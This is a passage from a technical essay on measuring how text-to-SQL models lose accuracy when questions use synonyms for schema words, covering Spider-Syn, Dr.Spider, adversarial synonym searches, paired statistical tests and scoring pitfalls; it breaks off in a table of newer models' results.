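The students changed 4,799 of the 7,000 training questions and 873 of the 1,034 development questions. The other 161 development questions are the same in Spider and Spider-Syn, so a score on the whole development set slightly understates the effect of the changes. The students used 273 words and 189 phrases to replace about 492 different expressions, with an average of one change per question. Schema words changed in 5,634 questions and value words in only 27, so Spider-Syn hardly tests value linking. The training and development sets share 52 replaced expressions, which account for 35 percent of the changes in the development set, so training on Spider-Syn prepares a model for some of the changes it is tested on.

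Because the students could choose any suitable synonym, Gan and colleagues considered the usual measures of agreement between annotators insufficient and relied on two rounds of review. In the first, the students reviewed each other's changes and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. In the second, native English speakers did the reviewing. To save time, the reviewers worked from a list of the replacements in each domain, without the questions. Part of the list for the domain "world" looks like this:

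| Original | Replacement | Times |
|---|---|---|
| country | nation | 35 |
| country | State | 11 |
| city | town | 11 |
| population | number of residents | 15 |
| population | number of people | 13 |
| greatest percentage of | most | 1 |

A reviewer can approve "nation" for "country" from such a list, but other pairs are harder to judge. If the database also records regions within countries, an American reader might take "State" to mean one of those. Replacing "greatest percentage of" with "most" could turn a question about shares into one about absolute numbers, depending on the rest of the sentence, which the list leaves out. The review therefore established that each pair was acceptable in its domain, which is a weaker guarantee than checking every question would give. Some ungrammatical questions also got through, such as "Which curriculum are taught on days MTW?"

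Under their rules, the students would generally replace "nationality" with "country", but not in the database that has both as separate items, because there the new word would change the correct query. Rewording a question can therefore cause the same kind of collision as renaming a column.

The other case is the question about dogs, where Gan and colleagues changed "dog pets" to "puppy pets". This changes the meaning, because only some dogs are puppies. They say they guarantee that the query stays the same, but not that the meaning does. The database has a pet type `dog` but no type `puppy`, so in their view a reader should still use `dog`. This is reasonable if the reader can see the stored values and the database offers no better way to pick out puppies. If the table also recorded the pets' ages, a careful reader might add a condition on age, and the original query would no longer be right.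 The case makes little difference to published scores, because few changes involve values and exact set match ignores values anyway.

### Leaving the name out, or changing it in the database

Users who don't know a column's name may describe what they want without using even a synonym for the name. Deng and colleagues built Spider-Realistic for this case. They selected 508 development questions whose queries compare a column with a value or use a column for a purpose such as sorting. Then they edited the questions by hand to remove or rephrase the names of those columns, and left the queries unchanged. For example, the stadium "with the highest capacity" became the one "that can accommodate the most people", and pets that "have a greater weight than 10" became pets that "are over 10 lbs". Only 1.8 percent of the new questions name every column that the query compares with a value, compared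 with 39.2 percent in the whole development set.

These edits require a system to do more than recognize a synonym. No single word in "can accommodate the most people" stands for capacity, so the system has to infer the column from the whole phrase. The edit about pets also adds a unit, and it is valid only if the database records weights in pounds. However, Deng and colleagues left the names of the returned columns unchanged. In a question about the "name, country, age" of all singers, they removed "ordered by age" and kept "from the oldest to the youngest", but "age" is still in the list of things to show, where a matching feature can find it.

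*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) substitutes synonyms in both the question and the database. The benchmark has 17 test sets with about 15,000 pairs of original and altered examples. Three of the sets alter the database, nine alter the question and five alter the SQL query.

To rename columns, Chang and colleagues started from a dictionary of synonyms for each database. A program picked some of the columns at random, renamed them (`country` to `nation`, for instance) and updated the queries. It did this five times and removed duplicates. The researchers kept only questions whose query uses a renamed column, because changes that don't affect the query rarely cause models to make errors. This gave 2,619 examples. Another 2,853 use abbreviations, such as `rank-pts` for `ranking-points`.

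For the questions, they first paid crowd workers to paraphrase 100 Spider questions, five times each. The workers saw a short description of the database instead of its schema, so the schema's names were less likely to influence their wording. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the meaning that the query requires. The researchers sorted these by type and used them as examples for OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, which wrote 20 new paraphrases per question. A second model removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and a set of rules removed those of the wrong type. Three annotators who knew SQL then reviewed the remaining paraphrases, accepting 63 percent and rejecting the rest for having the wrong meaning or type. On the 5 percent of items that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

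Spider-Syn is better for studying exact word matching than a test that paraphrases whole sentences, because it makes about one change per question. A whole-sentence paraphrase changes several things at once, so when a system fails on it, one can't tell whether the missing column name was the reason. Chang and colleagues fairly object that replacing single words misses much of how real users rephrase things. A word-level edit turns "teachers whose hometown are" into "teachers whose birthplace are", whereas a person would more likely say "teachers who were born in".

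This takes a lot of human work. In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) put the effort for another text-to-SQL benchmark, which has renamed table columns, at 253 hours.

### Where automatic synonyms come from

Programs can produce synonyms much faster than people, and they use four main sources.

WordNet is a dictionary database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. "Recommend" is in one set with "commend", for expressing a good opinion, and in another with "urge" and "advocate". A program that combines these sets without checking which sense applies will offer "urge" as a replacement for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

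A program can use word vectors to list the nearest neighbors of any word. These include synonyms, but also opposites and merely related words, since they occur in similar contexts too. Some researchers therefore adjust the vectors beforehand to push opposites apart. The list also doesn't depend on the sentence, so the program offers the same candidates for the head of a department as for the head on a body.

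Masked language models such as BERT do take the sentence into account. They are trained to predict hidden words, so a program can hide a word and collect the model's top predictions, or leave the word visible and collect the most probable alternatives. Short questions may not give the model enough context. When Gan and colleagues used a method of this type, BERT-Attack, it treated "head" in one question as a body part, so they added other questions from the same domain to the input. A more basic problem is that a word can fit a sentence well and still change its meaning, as when "cheapest" replaces "most expensive".

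An instruction-following language model is the most flexible source of synonyms because it can suggest phrases and consider a whole schema. *EvoSchema* describes giving GPT-3.5 a table's name and all its columns with their data types before asking for new names. Human annotators used similar context in *RobuT* (2023), a benchmark of questions about tables. They renamed column headers with the help of a synonym website but had to keep each name suited to the table's subject, such as changing "runner-up" to "second place" in a table about sports. Current language models are much stronger than OPT or GPT-3.5, so probably fewer of their suggestions would be rejected than the 37 percent in Dr.Spider. They can still suggest a good synonym that describes another column better.

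### How a worst-case search works

A worst-case search uses the same sources but selects candidates by the errors they cause in the model. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual procedure for attacking a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. A program starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and lists candidate replacements for each word. It ranks the words, usually by how much each one affects the classifier's decision, and replaces them in that order. After each replacement, filters check whether the grammar and meaning still seem acceptable. The program stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

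Gan and colleagues used a simpler search for the two automatic counterparts of Spider-Syn. A program altered questions and ran a text-to-SQL model on them. In further rounds, it altered the questions that the model still answered correctly, for example by replacing more words, and finally it combined the results of all rounds. One set takes its candidates from GloVe word vectors and the other from BERT-Attack. Both were built to defeat a version of RAT-SQL that uses BERT, so they may not be the worst case for any other model. As in Spider-Syn, the program could replace only words for schema items and stored values, not the reserved words.

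The result of a synonym test depends heavily on how the program searches for substitutions. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, attacked classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. One of them, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), labelled 88.8 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.6 percent when a program tried random synonyms until the classifier made a mistake. It fell to 26.3 percent under PWWS, a method that chooses synonyms based on each word's importance and the change in the classifier's confidence. A low score under PWWS shows that a program can find a rewording that causes an error, but none of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user's wording would cause one.

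A search also tends to collect bad synonyms. Suppose that 15 of the 30 candidates for a word are valid, and that a model fails on 10 percent of the valid candidates and 50 percent of the invalid ones. On average, it will fail on 1.5 valid candidates and 7.5 invalid ones, so five sixths of the candidates that cause failures are invalid, compared with half of the original list. The filters are supposed to remove invalid candidates, so the reliability of a worst-case test depends on how well they work.

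### How many automatic synonyms are real ones

Chiang and Lee checked both the candidate replacements and the filters. They first examined 4,140 news items in which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet. The classifier sorted news into four topics. For each replaced word, a program identified the original word's sense in its sentence and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense.

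Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2 percent matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4 percent were synonyms of some other sense, like "urge" in the film review. About 3.8 percent were a different form of the same word, such as another tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. PWWS succeeded on 57.25 percent of the test set, which Chiang and Lee find unsurprising given how few of the replacements were real synonyms.

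They then examined the other automatic sources before any search had taken place. They took the words that another attack, TextFooler, had replaced in the same news data, and generated 30 candidates for each word in three ways. On average the lists contained:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Opposites | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
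|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word vectors (adjusted) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best source gave a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five, assuming each list had at most one such synonym. BERT's lists also occasionally included antonyms.

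The filters did not fix this. One common filter accepts a replacement if its word vector is similar enough to the original's. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against opposites and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433, worse than chance, against other forms of the same word. A stricter threshold would therefore reject real synonyms before it rejected "recommends" in place of "recommend".

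Another filter compares vectors for whole passages, but these barely changed when only a few words did. Even after Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with their opposites scored about as well as replacing them with synonyms. A grammar checker did little better. Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 correct texts, and the checker reported 0.97 errors per text.

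These results are strong evidence that a successful automatic attack does not prove that a model fails on synonyms. The exact percentages are less certain, because a program decided which sense each word had, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym from a neighboring sense may sometimes read well. And Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the words in the "everything else" column. They argue that a word outside WordNet's synonym sets is unlikely to preserve the meaning, but "flight code" is a good replacement for "flight number" in a database about flights, even though WordNet probably doesn't list them as synonyms.

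A synonym with the wrong sense also doesn't always make the answer wrong. An article about football is still about sports if "recommend" becomes "urge". The 75.4 percent is the share of replacements that don't preserve meaning, and the share that make the old label wrong may be smaller. In text-to-SQL, a wrong synonym is more likely to change the answer, because a single noun can determine the table.

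The study concerns automatic attacks on English text classifiers, but it also casts doubt on the two automatic counterparts of Spider-Syn, which rely on the same kinds of sources and for which Gan and colleagues describe no human review. Low scores on those two sets could reflect a model's dependence on shared words, bad synonyms or both. The study doesn't discredit Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic or the reviewed parts of Dr.Spider, because people chose or approved the wording in them.

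### Errors in Spider-Syn and in the questions it started from

There seems to be no published audit of the replacements in Spider-Syn, but we can calculate how many would have to be invalid to explain a large drop in accuracy. A 20-point drop on 1,034 questions is about 207 additional errors. If invalid replacements caused all of them, at least 24 percent of the 873 changed questions would have to be invalid. That seems unlikely, since the words were hand-picked and went through two reviews, but it isn't absurd, because 46 percent of the crowd workers' paraphrases for Dr.Spider were invalid.

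Audits of the original Spider questions and queries, which Spider-Syn builds on, report widely varying numbers of errors. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports wrong reference queries for seven development questions, or 0.7 percent. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 faulty items, or 24 percent, using a much broader definition that includes ambiguous questions and data errors, such as stray spaces in one database that make many reference queries fail. Two graduate students independently classified every item, with an agreement of 0.86, and a third settled disagreements. In *SQLoom* (2026), Fu, Sun and colleagues corrected 378 faulty annotations of the training questions, which an AI agent had flagged and people had then reviewed.

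Wrong reference queries distort a synonym test less than invalid replacements do. If the reference query is wrong, a good system usually loses the point on both the original and the altered question, so the difference between its two scores stays about the same. If a replacement is invalid, the system loses the point only on the altered question, which adds to the apparent drop.

One Spider question illustrates both problems. It asks for all airlines that have at least 10 flights, but *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* points out that its reference query selects airlines with more than 10. Chang and colleagues give a crowd worker's paraphrase of the same question, "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights", as an example of replacing a value, where the intended change was from "10" to "ten". But the paraphrase asks for a count and the original asks for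 a list, so the two need different queries even after the reference query is corrected.

An AI agent could make such audits cheaper. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent, based on OpenAI's o3 model, that takes up to 30 steps to diagnose errors in a benchmark item. Using a language model to check a synonym test is risky, though, because it may misinterpret a word in the same way as the system under test, and then approve the item or reject it for the wrong reason. People should therefore review at least a sample.

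### Checking a replacement

The question "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" is a good one to practice on, because Gan and colleagues print it in all their versions:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Spider | Which courses are taught on days MTW? |
| Spider-Syn | Which curriculum are taught on days MTW? |
| Nearest GloVe vectors | Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW? |
| BERT-Attack | Which classes are taught on times MTW? |

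The first step is to identify the correct answer. The query has to return courses whose entry for days is `MTW`, presumably Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. "Courses" and "days" are therefore the schema words, and `MTW` is a stored value.

The next step is to check that each new word has the same sense as the old one in this sentence. "Trajectory" fails because it is a synonym of "course" only in the sense of a path, such as a ship's course. Chiang and Lee found this kind of error in most of the PWWS replacements. "Jour" fails because it is French for "day". "Classes" is right. "Curriculum" is questionable, since a curriculum is normally a whole program of courses, and the sentence also needs a plural. The best replacement for "courses" here came from a computer program, not the human annotators, so a careful procedure does not guarantee that every item is good.

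The next step is to compare each new word with every other name in the schema, and with the stored values if the system can see them. A replacement fails if it describes another table or column at least as well as the intended one. "Times" is risky here. If the database also has a column for the hours when courses meet, "times" points to that column, and a reader can tell only from the value `MTW` that the question is about days. A list of synonyms can't reveal this collision, because the same word would be fine in a database without the other column. Comparing vectors can help find replacements that need closer checking. Using BERT's vectors, Gan and colleagues found that the schema item most similar to "trajectory" was no longer the one for courses but "grade conversion".

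Fixed terms should stay unchanged, including proper names, codes, numbers, titles and words that determine the operation, such as "average" or "at least". The only one here is `MTW`. Writing out the three days would test whether the system can link them to the stored code, so that item would belong in a separate test of values. Specialized words often have no common synonym, and it's better to keep them than to force a replacement. In another of the printed questions, for example, BERT-Attack changed "mailshot", a mailing of advertisements, to "mailbox".

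For the last check, two people who have not seen the original question each get the altered question, the schema and some sample values, and write the query or mark the tables and columns it needs. A third person can settle disagreements. The replacement is valid if their answer is the original query or an equivalent one. They should also answer some unaltered questions, because people make mistakes on those too, but no one should see two versions of the same question. If they recover the reference query for 95 percent of the unaltered questions and 90 percent of the altered ones, only the difference of about 5 points is due to the replacements.

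It would be quicker to show people both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing, as linguists do to test for synonyms. In *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020), two native speakers compared 77 pairs of sentences, such as "Their world turned black" and "Their world reversed black", and judged that 82 percent differed in meaning. (The pairs came from suspicious entries in an annotated collection of texts, so the rate is not typical.) For a database, this method would wrongly reject "puppy" as a replacement for "dog" even where the query stays the same. Also, someone who has just read "courses" will understand "curriculum" more easily than someone given only the altered question, which is all the system receives.

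Blind readers would probably choose the right table and column for "classes" and "times" if the database has no column for hours, and they might well do so for "curriculum". They would probably have trouble with "trajectory" and "jour". An editor could avoid most of these doubts by writing "Which classes are taught on days MTW?" This changes one schema word and keeps both the code and the word "days", which identifies the column.

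## Measuring the drop

A synonym test yields two accuracies, one for the original questions and one for the changed ones. For example, when Gan and colleagues trained a version of RAT-SQL with BERT on Spider, its exact set match accuracy was 69.7 percent on Spider's development questions and 48.2 percent on Spider-Syn's. Some of that 21.5-point difference may come from chance, the scoring script, or other causes besides lost word matches.

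### Scoring each question twice

Every question in Spider-Syn has an original with the same correct query, so a researcher can compare the two results question by question. On 1,034 questions, 69.7 percent is about 721 right answers and 48.2 percent is about 498, a net loss of 223. Gan and colleagues print only the accuracies, so the split in this table is invented to fit them:

| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong | Total |
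|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 478 | 243 | 721 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 293 | 313 |
| Total | 498 | 536 | 1,034 |

After rewording, the model here gets 243 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and 20 right that it had missed. Rewording can help by removing a false match between a question and a column name. For example, replacing "highest" in the question about the stadium with the "highest average attendance" would remove the false match with the column `Highest`.

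Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Some questions are hard in any wording, for instance because the query has to join four tables, so results on the two versions tend to agree. The variance of the difference between them is

```text
Var(original − changed) = Var(original) + Var(changed) − 2 Cov(original, changed)
```

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. In the example, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.8 points with pairing and 4.1 without it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, analyzed 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula to detect the same difference.

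Spider-Syn leaves 161 questions unchanged. If the model answers these the same way both times, the net loss of 223 correct answers falls entirely on the other 873 questions, where accuracy drops by 25.5 points. A language model that samples its output may answer the unchanged questions differently, and those differences show how much its results vary without any rewording.

### McNemar's test

If synonyms made no difference on average, a question whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from that. With *b* questions newly wrong and *c* newly right, the statistic is

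```text
χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)
```

The formula leaves out questions with the same result in both versions. In the example, it gives (243 − 20)² / (243 + 20) = 49,729 / 263, or about 189. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. Some papers, such as *LLMAdBench* (2026), apply a correction by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives about 187 here.

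The conclusion doesn't depend on the invented split. The two accuracies fix *b* − *c* at 223, and *c* can't exceed 313, the number of questions the model originally got wrong, so *b* can't exceed 536. The statistic is therefore at least 223² / (536 + 313), or about 59.

When few results change, it's better to calculate the exact probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. The probability of a split at least that uneven in nine tosses is 2 × (9 + 1) / 512, or 0.039. The χ² formula without the correction gives about 0.020, which overstates the evidence.

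Both versions of the test assume that questions are independent, but Spider's are not. Its 1,034 questions use only 20 databases, and the annotators often made the same replacement in many questions about one database. A model that fails to connect "nation" with `country` can therefore get many questions wrong for the same reason. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Kotawala found that four of nine comparisons between neighboring models in the ranking had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. The number rose to six when the analysis grouped questions by subject. For Spider, a researcher can account for grouping by resampling whole databases instead of single questions when calculating the margin of error.

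If many models are tested at the 5 percent level, about one in 20 unaffected models will seem to have changed. The Holm procedure corrects for this. With *m* tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how the order of answer options affects language models, applies the procedure to 36 comparisons per benchmark. It also reports how many answers became wrong and how many became right. These counts matter because if 100 answers change in each direction, the statistic is zero even though 200 results have changed.

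A statistically significant drop can also be tiny. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on reworded benchmarks, including 15,858 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With that many questions, one small model's drop of 0.9 points was significant at the 0.001 level.

### Four ways to state the size

The same table supports several measures of the drop. Here *a* is the number of questions that the model gets right in both versions:

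| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | original accuracy − changed accuracy | 21.5 points |
| Relative drop | (*b* − *c*) / (*a* + *b*) | 31 percent |
| Surviving share | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 66 percent |
| Worst-of-several accuracy | share of questions right in every version | 46 percent |

The absolute drop is the most useful figure for someone who runs a system, because it gives the number of additional failures per hundred questions. But it can make a weak system look more robust than it is, because a weak system has fewer right answers to lose. Chang and colleagues, for example, tested RAT-SQL and the smallest of three T5 models on Dr.Spider's paraphrases with column synonyms. RAT-SQL's execution accuracy fell from 63.8 to 42.6 percent, and T5's fell from 45.3 to 28.6 percent. RAT-SQL lost more points (21.2 against 16.7), but T5 lost a larger share of its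 original accuracy (37 percent against 33).

The relative drop adjusts for the starting accuracy, but it becomes erratic when that accuracy is low. A fall from four right answers to two is a 50% drop, the same as a fall from 800 to 400. A system can also keep most of its score for a bad reason. *GLARE* (2026) compares a language model that writes SQL with a program that matches fixed text patterns. The program can seem robust to some kinds of rewording because it ignores sentence structure.

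Chang and colleagues use the surviving share, which they call relative robustness accuracy. It counts only questions that a model originally got right, so it ignores wrong answers that become right after rewording. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some right answers will become wrong even when the wording stays the same, and the surviving share counts those as failures of robustness. Running the original questions twice gives a baseline for this variation. The measure also uses different questions for different models, and a strong model's set includes more hard ones. Comparisons between two models are fairer when they use only the questions that both originally answered correctly.

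Worst-of-several accuracy suits applications where users need the same answer however they word a question. The score depends heavily on the number of versions. If a model failed on 10 percent of the questions in each of five versions, and the failures were independent, it would get only 59 percent of the questions right in all five. Real failures tend to fall on the same questions, so the actual figure would be higher. Two such scores are comparable only if they use the same versions. Invalid synonyms also have a larger effect as versions are added. If 5 percent of replacements are invalid, about 23 percent of questions with five replacements will have at least one invalid version, and a good system may fail all of those questions.

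A related measure from research on dialogue systems, the schema sensitivity score, describes how much a system's results vary across several wordings of the same schema.

### Controls

Even a precise drop may have little to do with schema words. Any edit makes a question less like the training data, and a model may have seen the original question, with its answer, during pretraining. Control edits help separate these effects. For the question about singers they could look like this:

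| Edit | Question |
|---|---|
| None | How many singers do we have |
| Synonym for the schema word | How many vocalists do we have |
| Synonym for another word | What number of singers do we have |
| Word order only | We have how many singers |
| Misspelled schema word | How many singrs do we have |
| Misspelled other word | How mnay singers do we have |

A model that depends on exact matches with schema names should do worse with "vocalists" and "singrs" and about as well as before with the other versions.

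Dr.Spider includes a control group of 2,819 paraphrases that keep the words for columns, values and SQL operations, which helps in comparing systems. PICARD, the most robust system that Chang and colleagues tested, lost 13.8 points on the column synonyms, compared with 21.2 for RAT-SQL. On the control paraphrases, PICARD lost only 1.3 points and RAT-SQL lost 7.3. Subtracting the control losses leaves 12.5 and 13.9, so most of the gap between the two systems seems to reflect RAT-SQL's larger losses on paraphrases in general. The subtraction is rough because the two sets contain different questions, and a better design would test a synonym edit and a control paraphrase of the same question.

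Gan and colleagues add another kind of control by scoring each part of the query separately. They use F1, which combines the share of the model's predicted items that are right with the share of correct items it found. On Spider-Syn, the score for `GROUP BY` clauses, which name columns, fell from 0.816 to 0.553. The score for `AND` and `OR`, which don't name columns, went from 0.979 to 0.977. If the model were simply failing on odd-sounding questions, it would probably have made more mistakes with `AND` and `OR` too.

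Word order needs its own control because its effect varies so much. Kostić and colleagues had a language model rearrange sentences, for example from active to passive, while keeping their vocabulary. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.64 points, compared with 7.72 for synonym substitution. But the two kinds of edit did not change the text equally. In one question, the synonym version changed several words and also turned the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of a psychological theory, into "Ladder of necessities".

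*SPENCE* (2026) found much larger effects on Spider. It ranks paraphrases by how far their syntax is from the original's, and at the most distant ranks every model lost more than 10 to 15 points of execution accuracy. *SPENCE* attributes this to the models' training data, which probably included Spider's questions or close copies. The most distant paraphrases may also use different words, so they don't test word order alone. Still, a researcher testing synonyms on an old public benchmark could easily mistake the loss of a memorized wording for a failure of schema linking.

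Misspellings break an exact match without introducing a new word. *GLARE* uses examples such as "kitchn" and "chiar". A model that handles "singrs" but fails on "vocalists" can probably use partly similar spelling. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a language model may split a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces and fail to recognize it.

It also helps to group the questions by their original word overlap with the schema, measured as the share of the tables and columns in the reference query that the question mentions. The question about French singers mentions `age` and `singer` but not `country`, so its share is two thirds. If the model relies on shared words, questions with a high share should have high accuracy at first and lose the most when synonyms replace those words. A large drop on questions with no overlap would point to another cause, because they have no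 matching words to replace. The groups should contain queries of similar difficulty, since a question is more likely to leave out a column when the query uses many.

### Errors in the score

Neither of the usual scores is exactly the share of correct queries. Suppose that, out of all questions, a share *f* has a wrong query that the script accepts, and a share *g* has a correct query that it rejects. With 0 for the original questions and 1 for the changed ones,

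```text
measured drop = true drop − (f₁ − f₀) + (g₁ − g₀)
```

Errors that are equally common in both versions cancel out, so the question is whether rewording makes them more or less common.

Exact set match can make *g* rise, because a synonym may lead a model to write `count(singer_id)` where it had written `count(*)`, which the script counts as an error. *SQLStructEval* (2026) shows that such changes of form are common in some current models. Across human-checked paraphrases of each of 200 Spider questions, GPT-5-mini produced an average of 13.2 different query structures per question, and Gemini-3-Pro produced 1.5. Even changing the order of tables and columns in the prompt altered GPT-5-mini's most frequent structure for 128 of the 200 questions.

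This could hardly explain the whole 21.5-point drop. Even if rewording moved a system from the average rate of wrongly rejected queries in the audit by Zhong and colleagues to the worst, that would account for only about 5.5 points. They also found a bug that is a more serious problem for rankings: the official script ignores the conditions for joining tables. The uncorrected script's ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.40 with the ranking under their stricter test, compared with 0.91 after the correction.

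With execution accuracy, *f* can rise because a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to be right by luck. This makes the drop look smaller. Suppose true accuracy falls from 70 to 50 percent and one wrong query in six happens to return the right result. Measured accuracy then falls from 75 to 58.3 percent, a drop of 16.7 points instead of 20.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) provides recent evidence on how often this luck occurs. For each question, a language model selects the tables and columns that might be relevant and fills them with invented rows. The data is then scored from 1 to 10 and revised up to three times if the average is below 8. A predicted query counts as correct only if it gives the same result as the reference query on both the original database and the new one. Under this rule, four systems lost between 2.4 and 6.1 points on Spider, depending on the system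 and the model that generated the data. Five systems lost 5.5 to 9.1 points on BIRD, and GPT 5.4 lost up to 14.1 of its 40 points on Spider 2.0. On Spider, the system C3 slightly led another system, Graphix, on the original databases but fell behind it under the stricter rule.

The method can miss errors too. Even with the best generator, the reference query returned nothing on the new database for 7 percent of Spider questions and 18 percent of BIRD questions. Many wrong queries also return nothing, so they would match the reference and pass. The method may also occasionally reject a correct query. Zhong and colleagues describe a basketball database whose winner column always agrees with the scores. If invented data breaks that rule, a query that compares scores will fail even though it would work on any real data.

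Habibollah and Rafiei did not reword the questions, so their figures don't show whether *f* rises when users choose synonyms. *AskWise* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses the questions from Bhaskar and colleagues in which the schema has two synonymous columns in place of one, and each column has its own correct query. In all 1,206 usable cases, the two queries returned the same result on the original data, presumably because the columns held the same values. Swapping two values in one column made the results differ in 424 cases, or 35 percent. Real databases seldom contain duplicate columns, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that running a query on only one database can hide which column a model chose.

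The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Chang and colleagues compared a T5 model with and without a feature that finds stored values by matching their spelling. When the paraphrases used synonyms for values, the feature raised the surviving share from 35.8 to 46.1 percent by execution accuracy, but lowered it from 67.2 to 66.2 percent by exact set match, which ignores values. Synonym studies therefore have particular reason to report both scores, as many papers do, including *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) for Spider. Running both versions of each question on several databases would remove most of the matches that occur by chance.

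### Comparisons that go wrong

People often compare drops measured with different scores. In Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), *VCoT-SQL*, the main system's execution accuracy falls from 88.0 percent on Spider's development questions to 80.4 on Spider-Syn, a drop of 7.6 points. The 21.5-point drop from 2021 was measured by exact set match, so comparing the two mixes progress in models with a change of score and can't show that about two thirds of the problem has gone. Kostić and colleagues show how much the choice of score alone can affect the drop. On a reading test, synonyms lowered GPT-4.1-Nano's score by 5.3 points when its answers had to match the reference exactly, 4.0 when they got credit for shared words and 2.1 for similar meaning.

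Another mistake is to take the starting accuracy from a different set of questions. Some of Dr.Spider's paraphrases imply a column by describing an attribute, such as "Who has worked the longest". PICARD scored 56.3 percent on these and 58.8 percent on the original versions of the same questions, a drop of 2.5 points. Comparing the 56.3 with PICARD's 79.3 percent on the whole development set would wrongly give a drop of 23 points. The same mistake can hide a drop. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scores 81.9 percent on Spider's development questions and 82.9 on Spider-Realistic, which removes column names. But Spider-Realistic contains only 508 selected questions, and GPT-4o may well have scored higher than 82.9 on their originals.

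Scores near the guessing rate also distort comparisons. On MMLU, where guessing gets about 25 percent right, Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 percent and lost 0.9 points to synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1 percent and lost 9.7 points. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its drop on this benchmark, and concluded that larger models are less robust there. At least part of that pattern must arise because the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B started at 62.8 percent and lost 8.1 points, which is 21 percent of its margin over guessing, whereas GPT-OSS-120b lost 16 percent of its margin.

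Text-to-SQL accuracy has almost no floor from guessing, because a random query is nearly always wrong. But easy databases can hide the effect of synonyms. If a database has only one table, a model will choose that table whatever noun the user picks. Habibollah and Rafiei count an average of about 25 columns per schema in Spider and about 76 in BIRD. A small drop on Spider may therefore mean that the model can match synonyms to the right columns, or that it had few wrong columns to choose from.

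## How large the drop is in text-to-SQL

### The 2021 results

Gan and colleagues first measured the effect of Spider-Syn on three systems that used exact-match linking. GNN represents the schema as a graph, and IRNet writes a simplified form of the query before the SQL itself. The third was RAT-SQL, which they ran with and without BERT. All had trained only on Spider's original questions. The scores are exact set match accuracy on the development questions, in percent:

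| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 51% |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 | 47% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | 29.1 | 46% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 | 31% |

The systems without BERT lost about half of their accuracy. RAT-SQL with BERT lost less than a third, which suggests that pretraining helped it handle synonyms. Even so, it scored slightly lower on Spider-Syn than GNN, the weakest system, did on the original questions.

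A program built the two worst-case sets by searching for replacement words that would make RAT-SQL with BERT fail. The model scored 38.0 percent on the set with replacements from GloVe vectors and 48.8 percent on the set with replacements from BERT-Attack. The 48.8 percent is surprising, because the search lowered the score no more than four students did by choosing everyday words. Perhaps a model built on BERT can often relate the words BERT proposes to the originals. The 38.0 percent is hard to interpret, because some of the GloVe replacements are poor, such as "trajectory" for "courses".

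The worst-case sets were also not the hardest for other systems. GNN scored 25.4 and 28.9 percent on them, but only 23.6 percent on Spider-Syn.

### Newer models

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for more recent models on the same two sets of questions. This selection is in order of the drop:

| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 83.8 | 77.5 | 6.3 |
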